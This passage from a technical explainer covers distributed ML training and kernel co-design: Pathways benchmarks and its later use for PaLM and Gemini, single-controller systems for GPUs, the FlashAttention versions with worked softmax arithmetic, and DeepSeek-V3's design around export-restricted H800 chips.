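| T5-Large | 770 million | 32 | 90,400 | 90,400 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 512 | 282,800 | 282,800 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 512 | 84,800 | 84,800 |

Another test compared SPMD with pipelining, both on Pathways, using a language model with 3 billion weights on 128 cores. The last column comes from the same idle-time formula used for GSPMD's pipelines.

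| Set-up | Tokens per second | Calculated idle share |
|---|---|---|
| SPMD | 125,700 | none |
| 4 stages, 16 microbatches | 133,700 | 16% |
| 8 stages, 32 microbatches | 132,700 | 18% |
| 16 stages, 64 microbatches | 131,400 | 19% |

The pipelines were about 5 to 6 per cent faster even though their chips should have been idle for a sixth or more of the time. Barham and colleagues explain that the SPMD version lost even more time to collective operations. The GSPMD team's pipeline was slower, though, so pipelines aren't better in general.

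### Training across islands

The 16-stage pipeline ran at the same speed on four islands of 32 cores as on one island of 128. Transfers over the data-centre network added no time because they overlapped with calculation.

Data parallelism puts more load on that network. Barham and colleagues trained models with 64 and 136 billion weights on two islands, which exchanged gradients at every step. For the larger model, each island had 1,024 cores and the exchange came to 1,030 gigabytes. The two islands still reached about 97 per cent of the throughput of a single island twice the size. At the time, multi-controller JAX could not spread a program over several TPU pods, because its collective operations worked only over the TPUs' direct links.

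Pathways could also switch between clients' programs with no measurable delay, as long as all the programs fitted in the chips' memory together. A single client sending 0.33-millisecond computations left the chips partly idle, but several clients together kept them almost fully busy. The scheduler could divide the chips' time among four clients in fixed proportions, such as 1:2:4:8.

The paper therefore mainly shows that a single controller can offer more flexibility with almost no loss of speed. The only gain in training speed over SPMD was about 6 per cent, from pipelining. A company could save more by combining scattered islands or filling idle time with other programs, but Barham and colleagues did not measure such savings across a data centre.

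### What the paper left open

Pathways suits TPUs partly because a TPU can run a long program, including its collective operations, without help from the host, so one dispatch can start a lot of work. A GPU's host typically launches many small kernels and also has to start the communication between GPUs. Google's engineers fitted the runtime to an existing chip and compiler, which is co-design in the loose sense.

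Barham and colleagues believed that most of their design would also work on large GPU systems, but they didn't build a GPU version. Ferhatosmanoglu, in *Pathways*, slides for a Cambridge seminar, lists the lack of a GPU version among several criticisms. Pathways also relies on Plaque, a closed-source Google system, to coordinate the hosts, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. The paper doesn't explain how Pathways handles hardware failures, and it tests few complete workloads in which chips run different programs.

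Barham and colleagues suggest that Ray, an open-source framework for distributed programs, could replace Plaque. In their tests, Ray was about ten times slower per computation, although it ran on GPUs and the two results are not directly comparable. They thought careful engineering could remove most of Ray's extra overhead.

A more serious gap is that the tests don't show whether Pathways made unusual models practical, as it was meant to. The Pathways paper warns that models, chips and software may become too specialised for current workloads, and Barham and Isard, who co-wrote it, had criticised existing systems on similar grounds in 2019. Their colleagues wanted models that send each example, or each part of one, through different weights. The paper left efficient support for such data-dependent routing to future work, and these models are also the most likely to trigger the slower form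 of dispatch.

### PaLM and Gemini

Google soon used Pathways to train PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. According to *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024), a literature review, PaLM trained on two TPUv4 pods of 3,072 chips each. Each pod split each layer 12 ways and the data 256 ways, and the two pods divided each batch between them without using a pipeline. PaLM thus needed Pathways to connect the pods, but made little use of its ability to run different programs on different chips.

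Google trained later models in a similar way. For the 7-billion-weight version of *Gemma* (2024), it used 16 pods of 256 chips and combined their gradients over the data-centre network. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) describes training the largest Gemini model on TPUs in several data centres, with one Python process directing the whole run and GSPMD dividing the work within each step. Goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on useful new training steps, rose from 85 per cent for earlier models to 97 per cent. The team credits this to keeping extra copies of the model in the machines' memory, which let training restart quickly after a failure, and not to the single controller.

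*Gemini 2.5* (2025), a later report by the same team, gives better evidence of the controller's own contribution. Hardware failures interrupted the training run several times an hour. Previously, each failure would have stopped training for ten minutes or more until replacement machines were ready. In this run, the controller removed the failed group of chips and continued training on the rest at about 97 per cent of full throughput. Each change took tens of seconds. With three failures an hour, ten-minute stops would take up half of every hour, while 30-second stops would take up 2.5 per cent.

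The controller also helped find chips that silently produced wrong results. When a step looked suspicious, the system repeated it and compared intermediate values from each chip. It repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps, and 6 per cent of these repeats revealed a real hardware error. The team found both features relatively simple to build because one program had a view of the whole system.

The chips spent 93.4 per cent of the run computing, but about 4.5 per cent of the computed steps were repeats or went back to an earlier state. About 89 per cent of the run therefore went to new steps. This is lower than the 97 per cent reported for the first Gemini, but the two figures come from different hardware and different ways of counting lost time.

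*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a study of Google's TPUs, reports that the use of Pathways grew rapidly over a year. Google Cloud also offers Pathways to customers, who can direct thousands of chips from one JAX program, according to *Introduction to Pathways on Cloud*. However, Google Cloud's *Port JAX workloads to Pathways* notes that running a user's own Python code on the TPU hosts is simpler with multi-controller JAX.

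### Training that continues after a failure

In the Gemini runs, all the chips still worked in step, so one failure briefly stopped everything. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) changed the training algorithm to avoid this. It divided the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model and share of the data. The learners train without waiting for one another.

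To keep the copies similar, the Google team divided the weights into 24 fragments. At each step, the learners send one fragment to a synchroniser that runs on CPUs, so a full round takes 24 steps. The synchroniser combines the changes from the available learners, giving more influence to those that have processed more data, and returns the updated fragment. If a learner fails, the others continue, and the failed learner copies their current state when it returns.

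In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, a chip failed about every 26 seconds. Eight learners achieved 88 per cent goodput, compared with 58 per cent for conventional training that could continue with fewer chips. The conventional method reached 88 per cent only when the simulation was reduced to 150,000 chips. A model with 5 billion weights, trained under these simulated failures, averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for conventional training.

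The real experiments used only thousands of chips and models with up to 9 billion weights, so the result for a million chips comes only from the simulation. Pathways manages the whole system, but Douillard and colleagues gave each learner and the synchroniser a separate client because a single client could have become a bottleneck. They designed the algorithm and the system together, which is co-design in the strict sense, although it did not include the chips.

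### Single controllers for GPUs

At Nvidia, Xhebraj, Lee and colleagues developed JaxPP, a system for GPUs that also uses a single controller, which they describe in *Scaling Deep Learning Training with MPMD Pipeline Parallelism* (2024). Each group of GPUs runs its own program, and GSPMD divides the work within the group. To limit dispatch overhead, JaxPP combines all of a group's tasks for one training step into a single request.

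Separate programs allow a better pipeline schedule. In GSPMD's version, every stage completes the forward pass for all microbatches before any backward pass begins, so each stage has to store the activations for all of them or recompute them later. JaxPP can start the backward pass for one microbatch while others are still moving forward, then free the memory that held its activations. With 4 stages and 64 microbatches, a stage needs to hold activations for about 4 microbatches instead of 64. At any moment, some stages are running forward passes and others backward passes, which doesn't fit a single program running in lockstep. JaxPP's utilisation was up to 1.11 times that of the best SPMD set-up, another modest gain.

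PyTorch traditionally used many controllers. In October 2025 its developers introduced Monarch, a framework in which one script directs a whole GPU cluster. PyTorch (2025) attributes the change to the growing variety of tasks in training. In reinforcement learning, for example, some machines generate answers, others score them and others update the model. This is difficult to program if each machine has to determine its own actions using only local information.

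Monarch keeps the controller from becoming a bottleneck by moving large tensors directly between GPUs and sending instructions through a tree of machines. If each machine forwards a message to ten others, the message reaches a thousand machines in three rounds.

The PyTorch team tested Monarch with reinforcement learning on up to 2,048 GPUs. The runs were stable and gave numerical results similar to those of existing software, but the team published no speed comparison. In another test, the team caused a failure every three minutes on 240 GPUs. Recovery was 60 per cent faster than restarting the whole job. It took an average of 90 seconds when a process failed and two and a half minutes when a machine failed. In *Featured projects*, PyTorch reports that Monarch now also runs on AMD's GPUs.

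### Where one controller is too slow

Reinforcement learning can also expose the weakness of a single controller. When a small language model generates answers, each token takes very little calculation. *Local Coordination for Efficient Small-Model RL on TPUs* (Chen, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect at Meta by running models of different sizes through Pathways on 128 seventh-generation TPU chips. Each training step generated 2,048 answers of 8,192 tokens each and then updated the model's weights.

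| Model size (weights) | Time per step (seconds) | Coordination by hosts | Communication between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 69 | 36% | 2% |
| 8 billion | 134 | 18% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 301 | 8% | 19% |
| about 200 billion | 729 | 4% | 26% |
| 405 billion | 3,334 | 1% | 39% |

The hosts' coordination takes about 25 seconds per step for the three smaller models and longer for the two largest. Its share of the step time falls as models grow because the rest of the step takes so much longer.

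Chen and colleagues then built LoCoJAX, which gives each host its own controller for generating and scoring answers. All the hosts still train the model together. For the model with 0.6 billion weights, LoCoJAX was 1.3 to 3.6 times as fast per step as Pathways on three sets of tasks. On short mathematics problems, it took 5.1 seconds on 8 chips, while Pathways took 6.8 seconds on 64.

On 64 chips, LoCoJAX needed 2.0 seconds for the same step. Two delays account for about two thirds of the 4.7-second difference. Before generation began, the Pathways controller spent about a second entering 2,048 requests one by one, and adding chips did not shorten this. With LoCoJAX, 16 hosts entered 128 requests each in less than 0.06 seconds. Each round of generation, which produced one token for every answer, then took 2.15 milliseconds with Pathways and 0.90 with LoCoJAX. Over about 1,800 rounds, the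 difference added up to 2.25 seconds.

These rounds are shorter than the 2.3 milliseconds that Barham and colleagues found were needed to hide the controller's overhead on 128 TPUs, although the chips and software have changed since. The extra time may not all come from dispatch, because Pathways keeps every chip in step for each token, while a LoCoJAX host waits only for its own chips.

The advantage fell to 3 per cent for a model with 32 billion weights on harder mathematics problems, which is within the measurement error. LoCoJAX also needed more memory for training, so one set of tasks that fit on 8 chips with Pathways did not fit with LoCoJAX. Pathways is still closed-source, and Chen and colleagues could not tune it as thoroughly as their own system.

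They also tried having some hosts generate answers while others trained the model. On 256 chips, with long answers and three quarters of the hosts generating, this split cut the time per step by about 15 per cent. For tasks with long prompts and short answers, it was slower at every size they tested, because training took up most of each step and now had fewer chips.

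## How FlashAttention computes exact attention with less memory traffic

FlashAttention speeds up a single operation, attention, on one chip, whereas Pathways and GSPMD spread a model over many chips. FlashAttention gives the same mathematical result as the usual method but moves much less data to and from off-chip memory. Dao, Fu and colleagues introduced it in *FlashAttention* (2022). They designed the algorithm and its kernel together, but for GPUs already on sale, so this was loose co-design on the hardware side.

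### The score matrix

Each token enters attention with three lists of d numbers, called its query, key and value. For a sequence of N tokens, these lists form three N × d matrices, Q, K and V. Leaving out a constant factor, attention has three steps:

S = QKᵀ

P = softmax(S)

O = PV

Each entry of S is a score for how well one token's query matches another token's key. Softmax replaces every score s with eˢ and divides it by the sum of its row, so each row becomes weights that add up to 1. Each token's output is the average of all the values, weighted by its row. A transformer layer does this in parallel in several "heads", each with its own Q, K and V.

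Q, K, V and O each have N × d entries, while S and P each have N × N. In the language model GPT-2, N is 1,024 and d is 64, so S is 16 times as large as Q. Standard attention writes S to off-chip memory, reads it back for the softmax, then writes P and reads it back. With 16-bit numbers, this moves 8N² bytes, while the two matrix multiplications take 4N²d operations. The arithmetic intensity is about d/2, or 32 operations per byte. Nvidia's A100, its leading GPU of 2020, has a ridge point of roughly 150 to 210 operations per byte. By the roofline rule, standard attention can reach at most about a fifth of that chip's peak speed.

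### A running maximum and a running sum

A kernel could avoid storing S if it finished with each block of scores before computing the next. Softmax makes this difficult because each weight depends on the sum of the exponentials across its whole row. Programs also subtract the row's largest score from every score before taking exponentials, because otherwise even a score of 12 would overflow FP16. The subtraction doesn't change the weights, but it requires knowing the largest score in advance.

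FlashAttention instead keeps the largest score so far and the sum so far for each row. When a new block arrives, the kernel updates the sum:

new sum = old sum × e^(old maximum − new maximum) + the new block's sum of e^(score − new maximum)

Suppose the first block of a row contains the scores 1 and 2. The maximum is 2, and the sum is e⁻¹ + e⁰ = 0.368 + 1 = 1.368. The next block contains the score 3, which becomes the new maximum. The kernel multiplies the old sum by e^(2−3) = 0.368, which gives 0.503, and adds e⁰ = 1 to get a new sum of 1.503. Calculating the sum directly from all three scores also gives e⁻² + e⁻¹ + e⁰ = 0.135 + 0.368 + 1 = 1.503.

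The output needs the same correction. If the three tokens have the values 10, 20 and 30, the weighted sum after the first block is 0.368 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 23.68. Rescaling it and adding the third value gives 23.68 × 0.368 + 30 = 38.71. Dividing by 1.503 gives the output, 25.8.

The 2022 kernel loads a block of keys and values into on-chip memory and then goes through the queries block by block. For each pair of blocks, it computes the scores, updates the running maximum, sum and output, and discards the scores, so it never writes the matrices S and P to off-chip memory.

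During training, the backward pass also needs P to calculate gradients. FlashAttention saves only the output and each row's final maximum and sum, then recomputes the scores from Q and K when it needs them. This adds arithmetic but takes less time than reading the stored matrix.

Dao and colleagues describe both techniques as well established. Milakov and Gimelshein published the running softmax in 2018, and Rabe and Staats used block-by-block attention to save memory in 2021. FlashAttention's contribution was to organise the whole calculation around memory traffic and put it in one kernel.

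FlashAttention is mathematically exact, but it adds numbers in a different order from standard attention, which changes the rounding. The difference can matter when the numbers are low-precision. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traced one kind of training failure to biased rounding errors in FlashAttention.

### How much traffic remains

Dao and colleagues give these bounds for the numbers a program moves to or from off-chip memory:

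standard attention: Θ(Nd + N²)

FlashAttention: Θ(N²d²/M)

N is the length of the sequence, d is the number of entries in each query, and M is the size of the on-chip memory, assumed to be between d and Nd. The symbol Θ means "grows in proportion to". The second bound follows from the loops. The keys and values contain about Nd numbers, so blocks of size M divide them into about Nd/M pieces. For each piece, the kernel reads all the queries, which are another Nd numbers, so the total is about N²d²/M.

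FlashAttention therefore reduces memory traffic by a factor of about M/d². An on-chip memory of 100 kilobytes holds about 50,000 16-bit numbers, so M is about 50,000 and the factor is about 12 for d = 64 but only 3 for d = 128. These figures omit constant factors, so they show only how the saving depends on d.

FlashAttention's storage grows with the text's length N, but its traffic still grows with N², as the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out. Doubling the length therefore doubles the memory it needs and quadruples the traffic. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on their bound for every value of M. Their proof uses the case where M equals Nd, in which the bound shrinks to Nd, the size of the inputs, which any method has to read. The proof doesn't rule out a better method for a particular smaller M.

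### The 2022 speed-ups and approximate attention

On an A100, Dao and colleagues measured attention in GPT-2 medium, forwards and backwards, for 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens:

| | Standard | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (standard = 1) | 1 | 1.13 |
| Off-chip memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

Memory traffic fell by a factor of nine and running time by a factor of nearly six. Moving 4.4 gigabytes at the A100's bandwidth takes about 3 milliseconds, so memory traffic was no longer the main limit on speed.

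Whole training runs sped up less than attention itself, because attention is only part of a transformer. With FlashAttention, training GPT-2 small on eight A100s took 2.7 days, compared with 4.7 for Megatron-LM and 9.5 for a widely used Hugging Face program. For BERT-large, trained on short sequences of 512 tokens, FlashAttention cut the training time from Nvidia's record of 20.0 minutes to 17.4. The saved time and memory could also be used to train on longer sequences. GPT-2 small with sequences of 4,096 tokens trained in 3.6 days, still faster than Megatron-LM with 1,024, and predicted text slightly better.

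Other researchers had tried to speed up attention by cutting operations. Their approximate methods skip or compress most of the scores, so the number of operations grows only in proportion to N, or slightly faster. Dao and colleagues compared several of them on Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with sequences of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens:

| Method | Speed (standard = 1) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
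| Standard attention | 1 | 59.3% |
| FlashAttention | 2.4 | 59.8% |
| Linformer | 2.5 | 54.9% |
| Linear Attention | 2.3 | 59.6% |
| Performer | 1.8 | 58.9% |
| Smyrf | 1.7 | 57.9% |
| Reformer | 1.3 | 57.6% |

Every approximate method in Dao and colleagues' table ran faster than standard attention, although they write that many such methods bring no speed-up in practice. The gains were small given that these methods remove most of the arithmetic. Only Linformer was faster than FlashAttention, and its accuracy was about five points lower.

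Longer sequences favour approximation, because the number of operations in exact attention still grows with the square of the sequence length. Some approximate methods became faster than FlashAttention at between 512 and 1,024 tokens. Dao and colleagues also built an approximate version of FlashAttention that skips whole blocks of scores. It was faster than every other method they tested at every length, so reducing the number of operations saves time if the remaining ones use memory efficiently.

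### Versions 2 and 3

The first version reached only 25 to 40 per cent of the A100's peak. Tri Dao's second version, from 2023, reached 50 to 73 per cent. It does less arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications, which the A100 performs about 16 times as fast as other calculations. For example, it divides the output by the running sum once, at the end, instead of after every block.

FlashAttention-2 also splits each sequence across the chip's groups of cores. The first version gave each head of each sequence to one group, so a single long sequence with 16 heads would leave 92 of an A100's 108 groups idle.

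On the A100's successor, the H100, version 2 reached only about 35 per cent of peak throughput. It did not use the H100's ability to run its matrix units in the background while other circuits do other work. Version 3, from 2024, alternates between two tiles, calculating the softmax for one while the matrix units multiply the other. It reached up to 75 per cent of peak throughput, according to Together AI's *FlashAttention-3*.

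### Version 4 and the shortage of exponentials

Nvidia's next data-centre chip, the B200, doubled the speed of the matrix units but not of the units that compute exponentials. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, calculated what this means for attention. In each clock cycle, one group of cores on a B200 can do 8,192 matrix operations but only 16 exponentials. A tile of 128 queries by 128 keys, with d = 128, needs 4 × 128³ operations and 128² exponentials:

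| Clock cycles per tile | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications | 2,048 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 |

On the H100, a kernel could compute the exponentials at the same time as the matrix multiplications, and the exponentials would finish first. On the B200, the two take equally long, so any delay in the exponentials leaves the matrix units idle.

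Version 4 therefore calculates 10 to 25 per cent of the exponentials in software, using the circuits for ordinary multiplication and addition. It works with powers of 2 and splits the exponent into a whole number and a fraction, for example 2^(−1.5) = 2⁻² × 2^0.5. The whole number goes into the exponent bits of the result, and a cubic polynomial approximates 2 raised to the fraction. The polynomial's error is at most 0.009 per cent, far below the 0.4 per cent that rounding to bfloat16 can add anyway. Moving a quarter of the exponentials to software cuts the exponential unit's time from 1,024 to 768 cycles. Calculating all of them in software would take too many registers.

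The kernel also skips most rescaling. It keeps the old maximum as the reference until a new score would require a correction factor above 256. In the earlier example, it would keep 2 as the reference when the score 3 arrives. The sum becomes 1.368 + e¹ = 4.086 and the weighted sum becomes 23.68 + 30e¹ = 105.23. Their ratio is still 25.8.

On-chip memory traffic limits the backward pass. Zadouri and colleagues estimate that it takes 3,328 cycles per tile, compared with 2,560 for the multiplications. The B200 lets two groups of cores share one multiplication, with each loading half of one matrix. This reduces the estimate for memory traffic to 2,688 cycles.

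FlashAttention-4 reached 1,613 trillion operations per second on a B200, or 71 per cent of the chip's peak. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's cuDNN library and up to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel in Triton, a higher-level language for GPU programs. Zadouri and colleagues helped Nvidia add many of the same techniques to cuDNN, which now performs about as well.

Nvidia also made its B300 chip compute exponentials twice as fast as the B200 because, it says, the matrix units had been idle while waiting for softmax. The next generation, Rubin, computes them two to four times as fast as Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, according to vLLM (2026). The hardware and the algorithm adapted to each other in turn, though nobody designed them together. Exponentials may become a bottleneck again, since Rubin's matrix units are five times as fast as Blackwell's for 4-bit numbers.

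### The fastest kernels of 2026

*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a faster kernel for the B200. With 16-bit numbers, it reached 1,787 trillion operations per second (79 per cent of the chip's peak), compared with 1,582 trillion (70 per cent) for FlashAttention version 4 in the same test.

For attention without a mask, they drop the running maximum and subtract the same constant from every score. This makes rescaling unnecessary, but the calculation fails if a score lies too far from the constant. They also replace every exponential with a cruder approximation that is 4 to 7 per cent too high. Most of this error cancels when the kernel divides by the row's sum, which is too high by a similar amount, but the gradients for the queries were still off by up to 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.24 per cent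 for version 4.

The gain is also smaller for causal attention, which most language models use and in which a token can't draw on later tokens. Its forward pass was 1.5 per cent slower than in version 4, and its backward pass was 8 per cent faster. The average gain over all 24 settings was 7.3 per cent. In the unmasked forward pass, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so less than 4 per cent is left to gain at this precision and clock speed.

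Further speed has to come from using numbers with fewer bits, which changes the result. The B200 multiplies 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones, but the kernel in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) was at most 2.13 times as fast as 16-bit attention, because the work between the multiplications didn't speed up. In *FLAMIA*, Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev (2026) trained with 8-bit attention that was 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as the best alternative on a B200, and the model's error rose only marginally.

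Low-precision formats store one scale for a whole block of numbers, so a large number from a later token can change how the kernel rounds numbers from earlier tokens. Information about later tokens then leaks into earlier positions despite the mask. A model trained this way looks better when tested with the same kernel and worse when tested with exact attention.

### A new kernel for every chip

Results on successive chips show how quickly a tuned kernel ages:

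| Version | Chip | Best share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A100 | 73% |
| 2 | H100 | about 35% |
| 2 | B200 | 19% |
| 3 | H100 | 75% |
| 3 | B200 | does not run |
| 4 | B200 | 71% |

*Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured up to 422 trillion operations per second for FlashAttention version 2 on the B200 with causal attention. Version 3 doesn't run on the B200 because Nvidia replaced the matrix instructions it relied on, according to PyTorch.

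Even chips of the same generation can need different kernels. *Evaluating CUDA Tile* found that a kernel in CuTile, another higher-level language, ran 2.5 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 on the B200 but was disappointing on the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card for workstations. *MpFA* (2026) reports that, conversely, kernels for consumer Blackwell cards can't fully exploit the data-centre chips.

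A new chip does not always require new kernels. FlashAttention kernels written for Blackwell also run on Rubin, though vLLM already uses versions tuned for Rubin. The kernels have also become easier to write. FlashAttention-4 is written in a language embedded in Python, and its forward kernel compiles in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for FlashAttention-3.

### Attention variants and compilers

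Researchers often want to change attention slightly, for example by lowering the scores of distant tokens, or by packing several documents into one sequence and stopping tokens from attending to other documents. In 2022 each variant needed its own hand-written kernel. Without one, it had to run the slow standard way, so a good idea could look impractical because nobody had written a kernel for it. *Flex Attention* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "software lottery".

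Ordinary compilers can use operator fusion to merge a mask with the softmax, but merging the softmax with the multiplication that follows requires the running sum, which they won't introduce because they only combine existing steps. FlexAttention, built for PyTorch by Dong and colleagues, therefore starts from a prepared FlashAttention-style kernel. The researcher writes a few lines of Python that change or mask a score, and the compiler inserts them into the kernel. The resulting kernels were competitive with hand-written ones for many existing attention variants, and researchers can combine variants without writing a kernel for each combination.

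*Flashlight* (2025) compiles ordinary PyTorch code into fused attention kernels without needing a prepared kernel. It also supports variants that FlexAttention can't express because the calculation depends on the data. Its kernels were as fast as FlexAttention's or faster.

FlexAttention still depended on compiler-generated kernels, which performed poorly on Blackwell GPUs. Users could do little to improve them because the compiler hid the details, and PyTorch's developers rebuilt FlexAttention on FlashAttention-4. Researchers can now write a new attention variant in a few lines of code, but a person or, more recently, an AI system still has to tune the underlying kernel for each new kind of chip.

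## How DeepSeek-V3 was designed around export-restricted chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its language model DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 on GPUs that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US export rules. Its engineers planned the model, number formats, kernels and the network between servers together, which is co-design in the strict sense except that the GPU was fixed. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

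### The H800 and the export rules

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence only for chips that exceeded two limits at once. The first was a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. The second was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performed 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second would score 4,800.

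Nvidia's H800 does nearly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. But Nvidia had cut the bandwidth of NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server, from the H100's 900 gigabytes per second to 400. This kept the H800 under the first limit, so Nvidia could sell it in China.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the transfer-rate test. A score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence, and the H800 scored more than three times that. The rule also covered smaller chips with high performance for their area, since a buyer could otherwise have combined many of them.

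DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs, eight to a server. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVLink delivers about 160 gigabytes per second in each direction in practice between GPUs in the same server. Each GPU also has its own InfiniBand card, which can send 50 gigabytes per second to other servers. DeepSeek connected the cards through eight separate networks, one for each GPU position in a server. This design needs only two layers of switches and costs an estimated $4,390 per GPU, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network. V3 trained equally fast on this network and on a single-network version.

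The design could have connected 16,384 GPUs. DeepSeek installed only about an eighth of that number, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints".

### Compressed keys and values

For every new token, a language model reads the keys and values of all earlier tokens from its KV cache. With ordinary attention, V3's 128 heads would each store a 128-number key and a 128-number value per token, for a total of 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

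V3 instead uses multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its previous model, V2. A learned matrix compresses each token's activations into 512 numbers, and the model stores only these and 64 more that carry the token's position. Two other learned matrices can turn the 512 numbers back into keys and values for every head. With two bytes per number and 61 layers, the cache takes 576 × 2 × 61 = 70,272 bytes per token.

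| Model | Bytes per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,272 | 9 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 327,680 | 42 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 516,096 | 66 GB |
| V3 with ordinary attention (calculated) | 3,997,696 | 512 GB |

The Qwen and LLaMA models already save memory by letting several heads share the same keys and values.

### Sending each token to at most four servers

Each mixture-of-experts layer in V3 has 256 experts, spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and uses eight of them for each token. A token crosses InfiniBand only once per server, because NVLink then copies it to the right GPUs. InfiniBand traffic therefore depends on how many servers each token is sent to, and V3 limits that number to four. The model scores every expert for the token, adds up the two best scores on each server, keeps the four servers with the highest totals and picks the eight experts from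 those four.

The limit halves the traffic in the worst case, when the eight experts are on eight different servers. Experts chosen at random would be on 5.3 servers on average, so the typical saving is closer to a quarter.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also calculates that four servers could serve about 13 experts per token with no extra communication time. NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, so each server can pass on 3.2 copies of a token over NVLink in the time one copy takes to arrive over InfiniBand.

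Moving all this data occupies 20 of the H800's 132 groups of cores, leaving 112 for arithmetic. The reduced NVLink bandwidth also made it inefficient to split individual layers across the GPUs in a server, as Megatron-LM does, so DeepSeek trained the model with a 16-stage pipeline instead.

### Communicating during the calculation

Even with the four-server limit, sending tokens to their experts and back took about as long as the calculation. If the GPUs had done one after the other, they would have been idle about half the time.

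DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, DualPipe, pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another, so the GPU can compute for one while the other's data is being transferred. DualPipe feeds in microbatches from both ends of the pipeline so that both kinds of work are available. Each GPU then has to hold the weights for two stages instead of one. The extra memory is manageable because the experts, which make up most of the model, are already spread over 64 GPUs.

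DualPipe also shortens the time that stages wait for work at the start and end of each batch. For P stages, the technical report gives:

standard schedule: (P − 1) × (F + B)

DualPipe: (P/2 − 1) × (FB + B − 3W)

F and B are the times for a forward and a backward pass, W is the part of B spent on weight gradients, and FB is the time for an overlapping pair of passes. Suppose computation takes 1 unit in the forward pass and 2 in the backward pass, including 1 for the weight gradients, and communication doubles the time of each pass. Then F = 2, B = 4, W = 1 and, with full overlap, FB = 3. With 16 stages, the standard schedule leaves 15 × 6 = 90 units idle and DualPipe leaves 7 × 4 = 28. Outside this idle time, each pair of passes takes 3 units with DualPipe instead of 6.

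During V3's training, GPUs were idle for about 2.1 of every 19.9 seconds. Zhao and colleagues put utilisation at 39 per cent of the 16-bit peak, or 44 per cent if the count includes attention scores that the causal mask discards. Most of the multiplications used 8-bit numbers, which the H800 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so utilisation was only about 20 per cent of the 8-bit peak.

### One outlier and a shared scale

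V3's 8-bit format has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. Its largest number is 448 and its smallest positive one is about 0.002. Before converting a tensor, a program normally multiplies it by a scale that turns its largest entry into 448. If one entry is far larger than the rest, this scaling can make the others so small that they lose precision or round to zero.

Suppose a tensor contains many numbers around 0.01 and one outlier of 896. The shared scale is 448/896, so the program halves every number before rounding it. The table shows what is left of four of the small numbers after it doubles them again, and what would be left if they had a scale of their own:

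| Original | With the outlier's scale | With their own scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 0 | 0.0015 |
| 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 0.0030 |
| 0.0052 | 0.0039 | 0.0050 |
| 0.0140 | 0.0156 | 0.0140 |

V3 therefore gives each group of 128 consecutive activations in a token its own scale, and does the same for each 128-by-128 block of weights. An outlier activation can now reduce the precision of only the 127 others that share its scale.

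The H800's matrix units can't apply a new scale partway through a sum, and they keep only about 14 bits of the running total when multiplying 8-bit numbers. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the limited precision caused errors of up to nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek's kernel solves both problems by moving the partial sum after every 128 products to the ordinary arithmetic circuits, which apply the scales and add the result to a 32-bit total. Two groups of threads take turns, so the matrix units keep working during the transfer.

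The shape of the blocks matters too. When DeepSeek used 128-by-128 blocks for activation gradients as well, a model with 16 billion weights failed after about 300 billion tokens. The engineers suspect that these gradients differ greatly between tokens, so a block that covers many tokens is likely to contain an outlier.

To test the whole method, DeepSeek trained two models, with 16 and 230 billion weights, once each in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. For each model, the two losses differed by less than 0.25 per cent. DeepSeek did not repeat the comparison at V3's full size. V3 used 16- or 32-bit numbers for attention and several other sensitive parts.

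The 8-bit format also reduces communication. DeepSeek-V3 sends activations to its experts using one byte per number and returns the results using two, so a round trip takes three bytes per number instead of four.

### What the $5.6 million covered

V3's training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 GPUs. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million, the figure that newspapers around the world repeated.

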